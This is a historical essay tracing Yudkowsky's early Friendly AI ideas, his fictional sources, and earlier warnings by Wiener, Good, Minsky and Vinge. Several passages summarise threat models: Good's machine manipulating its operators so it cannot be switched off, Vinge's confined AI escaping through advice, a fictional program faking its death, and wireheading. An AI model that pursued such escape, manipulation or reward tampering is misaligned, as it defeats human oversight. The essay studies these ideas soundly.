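The practical proposals fall in between. Yudkowsky presented *Creating Friendly AI* as a description of the cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI needs, and many of its proposals specify how goals, causes and concepts should connect inside a mind like the one in GISAI. An AI built differently might have no such parts to connect. He thought programmers could put most of the book's technical features into a fairly early AI, as structure without much content. That would have been an easy way to test whether they worked, but programmers would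 have had to build the early AI first.

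## Science fiction as a source

Yudkowsky often took his examples from novels, stories and films, because nobody could run his designs to see how the resulting mind would behave. In an appendix to *Creating Friendly AI*, he recommends five non-fiction books, two web essays and ten works of fiction, which he chose for plot elements that bear on Friendly AI.

| Work | Author | His comment, in brief |
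|---|---|---|
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Vernor Vinge | The first seven pages matter most |
| *Diaspora* | Greg Egan | A community of uploads; gets readers used to a strange future |
| *Quarantine* | Greg Egan | Deals fairly with technology that controls human minds |
| *Exiles at the Well of Souls* and *Quest for the Well of Souls* | Jack L. Chalker | A powerful computer under imposed laws |
| *Queen of Angels* | Greg Bear | A heartwarming AI |
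| *Feet of Clay* | Terry Pratchett | A heartwarming golem |
| *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* | James P. Hogan | None |
| *Cyberiad* | Stanislaw Lem | Very strange humour |
| *Exegesis* | Astro Teller | Light reading |

The count alone is weak evidence of influence, because in 2001 Yudkowsky had little non-fiction about the goals of a superhuman AI to recommend. One of the two web essays criticizes the other, and the non-fiction books are mostly about evolution, altruism and the mind. His use of particular stories in the main text is better evidence.

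### *Diaspora* and the Sysop

Egan, an Australian novelist, describes a future in which most people are uploads, whom he calls citizens. They live in "polises", which Yudkowsky pictured as computers perhaps a few metres across, each holding trillions of minds or more. A few biological humans remain on Earth.

In the passage that impressed Yudkowsky most, a new mind becomes a citizen once it is self-aware, and nobody can then intervene in it without its consent. The deepest level of the polis makes such intervention impossible, not just contrary to law or custom. A citizen who goes mad may therefore remain confused and in pain for a very long time, unable to authorise help or even to choose death. Egan calls this the price of autonomy. Yudkowsky wrote that the passage "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity".

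Yudkowsky printed the Egan passage twice, the second time with his own questions in brackets. He asked how the polis defines self-awareness and consent, whether the citizen had seen the madness coming, and why nobody in that position had authorised help in advance. He accepted the principle of requiring consent but not Egan's view of the harm that must come with it.

*Diaspora* was published in 1997, too late to have influenced the original "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky says in *Creating Friendly AI* that he needed more than a year to work out who the novel's one truly tragic figure was, so he must have read it by about the middle of 2000.

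The Sysop is Yudkowsky's version of the polis. The name is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer. An operating system gives each program its own section of memory and stops other programs from writing to it. Programs can only make requests from a fixed list, so if no request on the list allows damage to another program, even a badly written or hostile program cannot cause it. Yudkowsky imagined a Friendly superintelligence that applied the same kind of restriction to matter. Nobody could kill, harm or alter another person without explicit permission, just as nobody can violate conservation of momentum. Within their own space, people could do as they liked.

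Yudkowsky also described how the Sysop might come about. The first Friendly superintelligence would develop nanotechnology as fast as it could, turn itself into a Sysop or build one, and spread its machines over the Earth. It would then let everyone choose between uploading and staying on Earth, perhaps only while they thought about it. Those who uploaded would each own a six-billionth of the Solar System. Yudkowsky borrowed the word "Introdus" for this uploading from Egan, whose characters use it for their own mass uploading.

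He thought it would be fair to leave the Earth to the people who stayed behind if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Counting the Sun, the Earth's share is about one part in 333,000, so about 18,000 people would be enough.

He also used the property shares to answer Drexler's worry about beings that copy themselves into poverty. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give them a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power, so someone who kept making copies would use up only their own share.

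### The objections he considered

Some people told Yudkowsky that no Friendly AI would take so much power. He thought they were confusing unlimited physical power with the rule of a human dictator. Humans evolved a tendency to abuse power, so they are sensible to stop anyone from getting too much. A mind without that tendency could hold enormous power and hardly use it. He admitted that his case assumed that power corrupts only evolved creatures like us, and he had no way to test this.

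The alternative was to have many independent polises, as in Greg Egan's *Diaspora*. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why everyone became peaceful just because they were free, immortal and rich. If attackers have the advantage over defenders, one aggressive superintelligence is enough to start a war. If defenders have the advantage, a ruling class could create and torture trillions of minds behind defenses that no one could break.

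Yudkowsky compared the first danger to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. Suppose that each new superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor. The chance that none of the first *n* is one is

0.99ⁿ,

which is 37 per cent for 100 of them and less than 1 per cent for 500. A Sysop would stop the drawing of cards after the first one. But the first card could also be bad. By his own account, a late aggressor would swallow only the people who were not already behind the defences of another superintelligence, whereas a bad Sysop would have everyone in its power. His argument is strong if he is right that the chance of a bad first AI can be made very small, and much weaker otherwise.

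Others feared that a Sysop would meddle. Yudkowsky replied that it could be almost invisible. A person who hated the idea could do anything with his own matter, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky conceded that this sounded like a child's fantasy. He also expected the Sysop to unobtrusively watch the people who stayed on Earth, in case one of them built an AI on a home computer in order to torment it.

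Yudkowsky insisted that programmers should not write the Sysop into an AI's goals. He expected a Friendly AI to choose it as the best way to protect people, and to reject it if the facts were different. If no single entity could be trusted with power, for example, the AI would have to favour many independent civilisations. He applied the same reasoning to the claim that it is wrong to impose any one moral rule on everybody, which he also called factual. He was mistaken, because someone could know every consequence of a Sysop and still reject it on moral grounds.

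Yudkowsky may have got the aim of preventing coercion from the Extropians, but he credited Egan with the idea of making coercion physically impossible. The superintelligence was Yudkowsky's addition, since Egan's citizens have roughly human minds. He also added an explanation of how a world like ours could arrive at such an arrangement. He thought most of *Diaspora* was wrong as a forecast but valued it as a concrete picture of life under a real operating system.

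### Wireheads

In Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy", people send an electric current through the pleasure centres of their brains. Yudkowsky credits Niven with calling the habit "wireheading" and also mentions Spider Robinson's novel *Mindkiller* (1982), about the same subject.

Yudkowsky took the word "wirehead" from science fiction, where it describes a person who gets the feeling of success without succeeding at anything. He used it for an AI that pursues its internal indicator of success instead of what the indicator is supposed to measure. The evidence that programs can fail in this way came from Lenat, who had already seen a EURISKO rule inflate its own score.

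Yudkowsky also argued that the human case can mislead. People often told him that any sufficiently intelligent being would value pleasure above all else. He asked them to imagine an AI with a counter that records how many goals it has achieved. On their theory, the AI would decide that its real purpose was to raise the counter, and would turn whole solar systems into memory for storing larger numbers. But it could just as well decide that its real purpose was to *believe* that the counter was rising, and this reasoning has no obvious stopping point.

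His main answer was that an AI chooses between futures by its present goals. If it wants to help people and foresees a future in which it only raises its counter, it will see that nobody gets help in that future and try to prevent it. This argument is convincing for an AI that predicts the results of its actions and compares them with its goals, but less convincing for one that learns by repeating whatever made the counter go up, because such an AI may never compare the counter with anything else.

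### Loyalty by implant

The narrator of Egan's *Quarantine* (1992) has a brain implant that makes him loyal to an organisation. He knows the implant causes his loyalty, but he feels no less loyal. He later joins others with the same implant, who reason that only they are perfectly loyal, so only they can decide what the organisation really is. They remain loyal but no longer obey the people who installed the implants.

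Yudkowsky called this kind of control "Asimov-coercive", after the laws that Isaac Asimov's robots must obey, and used nearly the same term for Chalker's computer. He did not say what he had learned from *Quarantine*, so his debt to it is less clear than his debt to *Diaspora*. Egan's plot still illustrates a difficulty with imposed goals, which is that a mind able to reason about a command can also reason about what it means.

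### Djinn, golems and Hogan's computer

Yudkowsky thought that much fiction about dangerous machines repeated older tales about wishes that go wrong. He distinguished two kinds. In "diabolic" tales, a resentful servant, such as a djinn, obeys the words of a wish but twists their meaning, so that a man who asks for renewed youth becomes a baby. In "golemic" tales, the servant means no harm but does not understand. He took his examples from Pratchett's *Feet of Clay*, in which golems dig ditches ten miles long and polish dishes until they are paper-thin.

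He then described the difference more abstractly, picturing the possible interpretations of a wish as points in a space. Those that fit what the person meant lie close together in the middle, surrounded by others that fit only the words. A djinn's own desires push it towards the edges. A golem cannot tell the middle from the edges, so it may end up anywhere. Wording the wish more carefully removes some bad interpretations but does not help the golem find the middle.

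In Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), a computer causes an accident by carrying out its task too literally. It has to clear some ground for a construction project on the Moon, and it bombards the site because that is the quickest way, although people are working nearby. Researchers then isolate a more advanced system on a space station to find out whether humans could still switch it off.

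Yudkowsky mentioned Hogan's book with the scenario he remembered hearing from Minsky, in which an AI destroys the solar system to solve a mathematical problem. He classed Hogan's version as a case of "emergent pressures", in which a machine develops a dangerous drive that nobody designed. He was suspicious of such plots, and complained about how many novels include the claim that any sufficiently complex system will become self-aware. He thought anyone who predicted an emergent danger should explain specifically how it would arise. He also expected a badly designed AI to make many harmless mistakes in the laboratory before it made a catastrophic one. Hogan's researchers do get an early warning, but it comes from a system already at work among people.

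### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), one of Asimov's characters claims that a robot's brain would become unstable without the First Law. Yudkowsky called this a "pipe dream" because no physical process is friendly in itself. He said that trying to control AIs with Asimov's Laws was like trying to build starships with the warp drive from *Star Trek*.

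Asimov wrote many stories about how the Laws go wrong. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury circles a dangerous pool because a casually given order draws it forward and an unusually strong instinct for self-preservation pushes it back. Yudkowsky's quarrel was therefore less with Asimov than with people who treated a plot device as an engineering proposal. The 1998 draft of CaTAI already had its heading against "Asimov Laws", so the Three Laws are one of the oldest parts of his thinking about an AI's goals. They were a position he could argue against that nearly every reader already knew.

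### Williamson's guardians

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) comes closer than any of Asimov's robot stories to describing the danger of a Sysop. According to *AI Risk Opportunity*, Williamson's machines follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". To carry it out, they interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise people who resist.

Williamson's story is a precedent, but there is no sign that Yudkowsky had it in mind. *Creating Friendly AI* does not include Williamson in its fiction list or its references. The timeline's entry on the story ends by directing readers to Yudkowsky's book, but the compiler added that cross-reference. *Star Trek* had made the phrase "Prime Directive" famous by 1998, so the CaTAI heading from that year, "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", need not echo Williamson.

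Unlike Williamson's machines, the Sysop would act on consent. It could not lobotomise anybody who objected, and it would let people risk their own lives. But Williamson's machines also begin with a kind aim and the power to carry it out. A Sysop that slightly misunderstood consent could end up much like them, which makes Yudkowsky's bracketed questions to Egan more important than they look.

The timeline lists other fictional precedents that are not on Yudkowsky's list. In Dennis Feltham Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of them improves itself enough to take control of the planet. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads by breaking into other computers, makes itself more intelligent, and fakes its death so it can grow in secret. These plots are closer to Yudkowsky's worries in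 2001 than those of most of the books he recommended.

### What he thought the stories left out

Yudkowsky also learned from fiction by listing its mistakes. Film AIs, he noted, think at exactly human speed except when somebody asks them for a calculation, and the evil ones feel a need to make speeches justifying themselves. He argued that humans make such speeches because their ancestors needed allies within a tribe, and that an AI that set out to exterminate humanity would have no reason to make them. He did think two clichés were fairly realistic. A spaceship's AI could beat anyone in the crew at chess, and a new AI could take over the world's computer networks in five minutes, because humans are so bad at network security.

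Yudkowsky found an unusually exact example in *Terminator 2* (1991). In the cinema version, a killer robot seems to become more human just by spending time with a boy. In about twenty minutes of cut footage, the boy switches on the robot's ability to learn and tells it to pick up human behaviour. Yudkowsky thought the cinema version was the better film, but that the longer version explained the change better because the robot changes itself in response to instructions.

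Yudkowsky thought the most important idea missing from science fiction was a mind whose goals do not centre on itself. Its stories were about AIs that suppressed their selfishness, rebelled or learned to love. He argued that evolution added selfishness to human minds, and that an AI would not have it unless somebody put it there. The books on his list about evolutionary psychology were far more useful for that argument than the novels.

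Yudkowsky also could not learn from the novels how to build anything. Egan could state that the deepest level of a polis prevents interference, but Yudkowsky had to explain how programmers could give a self-modifying AI a lasting aim of that kind. He did not credit any story with a method for doing so.

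## From trusting superintelligence to designing its goals

For most of these years Yudkowsky did not think anyone needed a method for giving a self-modifying AI a lasting goal, because he expected a superintelligence to work out what was right and do it. He kept that expectation well after he had lost confidence that humans would survive. When he began to design an AI's goals, he still half believed that a superintelligence would find the right ones on its own.

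### The argument of December 1996

On 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky explained to Twirlip why he trusted the Powers, because he realised that "The Powers will be ethical" had sounded like worship. In the same message, he defended the claim that Powers are incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky wrote that minds act on goals, and that most goals are subgoals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. Questioning such goals is useful, because a person who already has a tissue need not cross the room. Most chains of reasons end in a goal that evolution or upbringing instilled and nobody has justified. He defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself and depends on no other, and compared it to the First Cause, the uncaused cause that some philosophers put at the beginning of the universe. He expected such a goal to be the same for every mind. A Power would question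 all its goals, arrive at the concept of a self-justifying goal and look for one. Until it found one, it would follow the same "Interim Meaning" as he did.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that one goal justifies itself to everybody. A chain of reasons could end in a different place for each person, or in a preference that has no justification. Yudkowsky also assumed without argument that a goal that depends on no other goal does not depend on who holds it. Twirlip had objected that, to him, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him.

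If such a goal exists, a smarter mind should have a better chance of finding it than we do. But a search needs some test for recognising the answer, and programmers who wrote that test would already be choosing much of what the AI ended up pursuing.

A mind might also discover what is right and not care. Later that month Yudkowsky conceded that he could not disprove the existence of Powers that were not bound by ethics. Another list member, Hara Ra, quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that whether a Power obeyed the ethics it discovered would depend on how far it could redesign itself. This is why he already opposed Laws of Robotics in 1996. He thought built-in goals were dangerous because they might stop a Power from doing right, and that the safeguard was its freedom to rewrite them. Hara Ra replied that replacing "Powers" with "God" would turn the thread into theology.

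The argument also did not guarantee that humans would survive. Yudkowsky wrote that the Powers would know whether our lives had objective meaning. If they had none, he did not, "ethically speaking", care whether the Powers ground us up for spare atoms. He believed that our lives did have meaning, but said that some of his reasons were unpublished. The possibility that troubled him in 1998 was already part of the argument in 1996, but he thought then that he could set it aside.

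### Which goals survive, 1998

By September 1998 Yudkowsky thought that ethical Powers might take humans apart because it was efficient. In "Singularity Analysis", he admitted that he had no idea what "ethical" meant when he had used the word to describe the Powers. But he still held that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and he now had an argument for why a superintelligence would act on the answers.

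Suppose an AI has some arbitrary goals, which somebody simply put in, and some logical goals, which it has reasons for. It rewrites itself many times and reconsiders its goals each time. An arbitrary goal that fades out at any stage will not come back, because nothing supports it, but the AI can always work out a logical goal again. Yudkowsky gave an 85 per cent chance that logical goals were certain to win beyond some level of intelligence, and thought they almost certainly would win even if there was no such level. He applied this to people too, and thought that anyone who expected to become superintelligent and still enjoy chocolate was engaging in wishful thinking.

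This works only if the AI has some reason to give up an arbitrary goal. Learning more truths need not undermine a goal, because a goal is not a belief. An AI that wanted only to collect stamps could learn everything about the universe without finding a fact that contradicted that goal. Yudkowsky's 2001 answer to wireheading was that an AI chooses between futures by its present goals, which protects the stamp collector's goal as well as a benevolent one. In 1998 he had rated it "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences could end up with arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that humans had programmed, and warned readers not to try it.

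Yudkowsky thought humanity's fate depended on whether a superintelligence needed atoms for anything, whether it valued humans, and whether it would upgrade them by force.

| Does it need atoms? | Does it value humans? | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | They die |
| Yes | Yes | They become superintelligent or stay human, whichever is more efficient |
| No | Yes | They become superintelligent if it forces them to; otherwise they live in a simulated world until they grow up |
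| No | No | It probably gives them all the computing capacity they want, or leaves them alone |

He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, said these arguments changed every month, and concluded that he did not have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. Humans die in only one of the four cases, but he did not say how likely each case was.

### Interim goal systems

Yudkowsky felt able to go ahead without the answers because of an idea he described in "Interim Goal Systems", a section of the 1998 draft of CaTAI. An AI would begin without knowing what is worth doing. It would act on interim goals until it was intelligent enough to know a goal with real value, and then pursue that goal. If it became certain that no goal had any value, it would stop acting.

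Let *p* be the chance that some goal has real value, and let *V*(*A*) and *V*(*B*) be what two actions are worth in that case. If nothing has value, both are worth zero. The advantage of *A* over *B* is then

*p* × [*V*(*A*) − *V*(*B*)] + (1 − *p*) × 0.

This has the same sign for any *p* above zero. A mind can therefore ignore the possibility that life is meaningless, and Yudkowsky thought people could reason the same way. This is partly why his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed with the odds. *The Singularitarian Principles*, his statement of belief for activists, similarly maintains that what people believe about the Singularity should make little difference to what they do.

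The algebra is sound, but it does not show which action has the higher value. Yudkowsky assumed that creating a smarter mind was the best step towards any real goal, since such a mind could discover the goal and pursue it. That holds for many possible goals but not all. If the real goal is human survival, building a mind that may kill everyone could be the worst possible action.

On 24 March 1999, in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Dan Fabulich (1999) rejected the choice between objective value and no value at all. He argued that goals might be real but subjective, with value only to the person who has them. He might put a negative value on the AI breaking him down for spare parts while the AI put a positive value on it, and both would be right. In that case, he argued, he should oppose building the AI.

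This adds a term to the sum that does not cancel. If *q* is the chance that value is subjective, the advantage of building the AI, from Fabulich's point of view, is

*p* × (its objective value) + *q* × (its value to Fabulich).

Suppose that building superintelligence is worth +1 if morality is objective, and −10 to Yudkowsky if it is not, because he dies. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of these two cases, he should support the project only if *p* is more than ten times *q*, so his decision depends on the probabilities.

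Yudkowsky replied a few hours later that the section Fabulich had read was out of date. He had separated interim goal systems from the idea of objective morality. The AI would assume only that one option in each choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. Under the revised Prime Directive, designers were to spread an AI's goals through everything the AI knew, instead of storing them in a few special symbols, so that the goals would reassemble themselves if the AI's architecture changed.

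The reply removes an assumption from the design but does not answer Fabulich's objection. If the AI does what is most correct to the AI, he still has no reason to want it built. Yudkowsky had also given up the premise that made the AI trustworthy. An AI that starts with no goals and assumes that some option is best needs a source for its idea of "best". If it could not count on finding an objective morality, the programmers were the obvious source.

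Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion in 1999, and that summer he defended his hope that superintelligence would be benevolent against den Otter. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999, updated 2000), he still wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors", much as Moravec had welcomed machines as our heirs.

### Where the early trust came from

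Yudkowsky (2008) looked back on these years in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, beginning that September. He wrote about his younger selves in the third person, as Eliezer1996, Eliezer2000 and so on.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Yudkowsky traced his early trust in superintelligence to his reaction against his parents, who used to tell him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence. He concluded that people who said this did not understand intelligence. He had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking, and he noticed that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. When someone objected that intelligence had nothing to do with being good, he took it for denial, and decided that superintelligence must imply "supermorality". His examples show that morality needs some intelligence, but not that more intelligence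 always brings more morality.

*Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes another source of his general optimism. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle argued against people who predicted famine and resource exhaustion. He learned to suspect that anyone who talked about the risks of technology wanted to regulate it out of existence.

He found much less support on the list. Twirlip, Fabulich and den Otter all argued against the belief, and More expected powerful beings to cooperate because they would gain from it, not because they would discover a moral truth. The idea has precedents in Plato's dialogues, where Socrates claims that nobody knowingly does wrong, and in Kant, who held that morality binds every rational being, but Yudkowsky did not cite either of them in setting out the argument. He did recall that philosophers who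 called the redness of red indescribable had made it seem respectable to treat rightness as equally mysterious. His writing from the time fits this memory. In 1996 he compared moral truth to an explanation of consciousness, and in 1998 his best candidate for an objective goal was the felt quality of pleasure.

Vinge's influence may have worked in the opposite direction. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he asked whether people could guide events in a way that let humanity survive. Someone who expected the Powers to find the right answer by themselves had little reason to pursue that question.

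### The institute and the fallback morality

Yudkowsky began the subpaper on Friendly AI about two months after he and Atkins founded the Singularity Institute. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why. At the time he still believed that building a superintelligence was right if anything was, and that nobody therefore had a legitimate reason to fight over it. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless".

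That preference should not have counted on his premises, because if life is meaningless, it is not particularly right to respect anyone's wishes. But people who had the preference would have a motive to back a rival project that respected it, and the conflict would hinder the Singularity even if life did have meaning. So he had a reason within his own theory to give the AI a fallback morality.

He was also thinking of Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably prefer not to die in either case. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should not come to regret it. He ruled out keeping quiet about the problem because people are poor deceivers and somebody might invent a reliable lie detector before the Singularity.

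He remembered this as a "tiny lonely thought" of his own, but Fabulich had put a very similar one to him eighteen months earlier. In both versions, a person does not want the AI to use him up, whatever the truth about objective morality, and so has reason to oppose the project. Fabulich thought such wishes might be all there is to morality, while Yudkowsky in 2000 wanted to provide for them only in case morality turned out to be empty. In the summer of 1999, Den Otter had also complained about trusting to benevolence. Yudkowsky's critics on the list therefore probably influenced his change of mind.

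The evidence for the institute's importance is mainly Yudkowsky's recollection eight years later, though the timing supports it. His work on goal systems had left open where the AI's standard of correctness would come from, and he had learned from the list why people would care. After July 2000 he also had a funder he felt answerable to and an organisation that planned to build the AI.

Yudkowsky recalled that he had not expected the fallback to be especially hard or slow to work out, which agrees with the "small subpaper" he had promised the list. He had once had a general argument that the AI would be good, but now he had to examine specific ways it could go wrong, including honest mistakes and tampering with its own measure of success. His design had to keep an AI benevolent whether or not moral truth existed.

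### The 2008 posts and the texts of the time

Yudkowsky's memory is most reliable about the general course of his beliefs. He recalled believing that superintelligences would automatically do right while admitting that he did not understand what rightness was, and "Singularity Analysis" contains the same admission. He also recalled the reasoning behind interim goals, an argument for setting aside the case in which life has no meaning. But his summary is simpler than what he wrote at the time. By September 1998 he openly acknowledged that the right thing might be to kill everybody, and in 1999 he put the chance of benevolence at 50% at most.

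In 2008 he also denied that his discovery of the Singularity had been a thunderbolt, saying that he "wasn't that much of a drama queen". His 1998 account of page 47 is much more theatrical, but in both he knew immediately what he would do with his life.

Yudkowsky's later account conflicts most clearly with the 1996 record on definitions. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he claimed that in 1996 he would have been reluctant to define intelligence, because he had seen researchers define it as something easy and then build that. Yet in December 1996 he told Twirlip that he had a "technical definition" of smartness and quoted it. He was right in the narrower sense that this definition was not mathematical. He thought his refusal to define terms had allowed sloppy reasoning, but the term that undermined his argument about the Powers was "ethical", which he had in fact left undefined.

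In the same post, Yudkowsky recalls his early idea of a mind's parts as things like the visual cortex, and contrasts it with mistaken designs that include a "stock-market trading module". In 1999, however, he had proposed a module for cash flow.

Yudkowsky recalled first seeing a threat to all intelligent life during a debate about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. Others argued that defence would be easy, and he replied that not even diamond walls would stop a nuclear weapon. His recollection fits the texts if the end of humanity is distinguished from the end of all intelligent life. In 1996 he could contemplate the end of humanity, but he expected the Powers to carry on, whereas a nanotechnological war might leave nobody. He recalled that the discovery changed his reason for hurrying to build AI but not the plan itself. The 1996 announcement of "Staring into the Singularity" and *The Plan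 to Singularity* (1999) support this, since both call for speed.

In 2008 he also blamed himself for thinking that calling something his "best guess" excused acting on it. He had used that phrase in September 1998 to describe his dedication to the Singularity.

As Yudkowsky later remembered it, he had not yet given up the old belief in 2001, and saw Friendly AI as a contingency plan that improved his strategy in case life turned out to be meaningless. Consistent with this, he mentioned in passing in a June 2002 message to SL4, another mailing list, that Friendliness could also handle an objective morality. In the same message he explained that he no longer based the AI's morality on an appreciation of life, truth and joy because he thought that, without an objective morality, individuals could legitimately disagree about the value of those things. Fabulich had made a similar argument in 1999.

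In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky placed the real break in his thinking in late 2002, when he worked out what his 1997 proposals would have done if anyone had built them. Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to the posts, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, puts it in 2003. He wrote that before the break he had acknowledged the problem of Friendly AI without feeling that he could fail at it. He had argued for going ahead because more careless projects might otherwise get there first, and he argued in much the same way in *Creating Friendly AI*.

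## Earlier warnings and proposals about the goals of superhuman AI

When Yudkowsky began to examine how an AI's goals could go wrong, mathematicians and computer scientists had been writing about the goals of powerful machines for forty years. Most of them only gave warnings. Some also made proposals, though hardly any were precise enough to program. This work appeared mostly in journals and conference volumes that a self-taught writer on the web was unlikely to see, and Yudkowsky thought there was little useful work to build on. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he complained that almost everybody who discussed the subject talked about "Asimov Laws" and about restraining or controlling AIs, and he listed only two web texts specifically about Friendly AI, by J. Storrs Hall and Peter Voss.

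### Stating a purpose badly

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can do only what its programmers put into it. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had learned to beat him, and Wiener expected learning machines to find strategies faster than their makers could understand them.

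Wiener warned that people might be too slow to stop a machine. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production months earlier. A machine that plans a war by the rules of a war game might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

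He also thought that people want a mechanical servant to be both intelligent and obedient, but cannot have both completely. A clever Greek slave in ancient Rome, for example, must often have controlled his less intelligent master.

Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later that a machine has no will and that only what people have put into it can come out. But Wiener's bottle factory does harm without a will, by following instructions from which its owner left something out.

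Wiener asked scientists to imagine the full consequences of a technique before using it, but he did not offer a design. He returned to the problem in his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In a passage reproduced by Brain Pickings, he worried about leaving decisions to a machine "of which we must ask the right questions in advance".

Like Yudkowsky, Wiener illustrated the danger with stories about wishes, including that of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it nearly drowns him. In Yudkowsky's terms the broom is golemic, because it means no harm and does not understand. But *Creating Friendly AI* does not refer to Wiener, and both men could have taken the comparison from folklore, so Wiener's article is a precedent but not necessarily a source.

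Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, warned that when we let a servant choose the means, we may find out too late that it has misunderstood our goals. He thought better instructions would not be enough, because our goals are themselves ambiguous. He saw the greatest risk in programs that make themselves more powerful, which people would be tempted to build partly to avoid working out what they want. Then "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead the machines to put their goals ahead of ours. According to a note on one web copy, Minsky considerably revised the afterword, so some of this wording may be later than 1984.

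Minsky came very close to the problem of Friendly AI in his afterword to a 1984 edition of Vinge's novella, but there is no sign that Yudkowsky had read it, so it too is a precedent rather than a known source. The book that converted Yudkowsky to the Singularity was evidently the 1987 collection, which does not seem to have reprinted the afterword. Some of Minsky's thinking did reach him, since he recalled hearing from Minsky about the AI that uses up the solar system to solve a mathematical problem.

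### Good on switching the machine off

I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that people should give superhuman machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

By 1970 I. J. Good was less confident that such machines could be controlled. *AI Risk Opportunity* reproduces his answer to people who thought they could always switch off the power. The machine could recommend who should operate it and advise paying them well. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and eventually imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that we should watch the machine's "motivation", as we should with politicians.

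The argument assumes only that people take the machine's advice because it is usually good, and that each step looks reasonable to them when they take it. The machine does not need a body or weapons. Good did not explain how to observe a machine's motivation, or what to do if that motivation turned out to be bad.

Good also considered what would be lost if machines replaced us. He gave a society of unconscious machines a value of zero because nobody would be there to enjoy it, however complex and interesting it might be. He thought this was still better than many human societies, which he gave a negative value because a few people lived in luxury while most lived in misery.

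Good wanted somebody to start an association to study these questions, and he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, came close to what he had asked for, although its founders set out to build a superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky very likely knew Good's remark about docility, because Vinge quotes it in the 1993 essay. Vinge adds that Good captured the essence of the runaway but "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". That is unfair to Good's 1970 article and suggests that Vinge had not read it. If Yudkowsky knew Good mainly through Vinge, he would have had no reason to look for the article. Good's argument about the power switch is therefore a precedent rather than a likely source.

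### Why Vinge thought confinement would fail

Nuclear and nanotechnological dangers encouraged people to think about containment, and some hoped to contain a superhuman AI too. According to Vinge, Drexler proposed confining such machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over a period of years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

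At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge's prisoner is only a faster human, and a better kind of mind would presumably escape more easily.

Vinge's argument is strongest when the masters have to trust advice they cannot check. If they ask only for mathematical proofs, a simple program can check every step. Nobody can check a plan for running an economy or a design for a complicated machine that way, and those are what people would most want from a superhuman mind. C. Maxwell Cade had described a similar dilemma in 1966, in a passage included in *AI Risk Opportunity*. A government that limits the data it gives a superhuman machine also limits the quality of the machine's decisions, but a government that gives it everything practically surrenders the country to its judgement.

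In 1999 Yudkowsky told Jeff Davis that a cautious team could not keep a transhuman AI contained, giving much the same reason as Vinge had in his essay. In 2001 he told designers to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain an AI. He had known the essay since at least 1998 and probably drew on it.

Vinge's essay also contains an early form of one of Yudkowsky's favourite arguments. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building an AI, but he noted that millions of years of evolution had made humans see competition as deadly. A creature built from nothing, he wrote, might be much more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". Yudkowsky told den Otter in 1999 that he would sooner trust an AI than an upload, and he later argued at length that selfishness is a product of evolution. He drew most of the argument from evolutionary psychology, but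 Vinge had already applied the idea to superhuman minds and was probably a source for that step.

Vinge thought human extinction was possible and might not be the worst outcome, because superhuman minds might keep minds like ours as components, some of them only to process signals. He did not conclude that a mind built from nothing would be safe.

### Asking the machine what is right

In "Ethical Machines" (1982), Good asked whether people must solve the problems of moral philosophy before they can design an ethical machine. After 2,500 years, he wrote, those problems were "nowhere near solution". He suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them. He also imagined a machine that would work out a consistent general theory from discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour that people call ethical.

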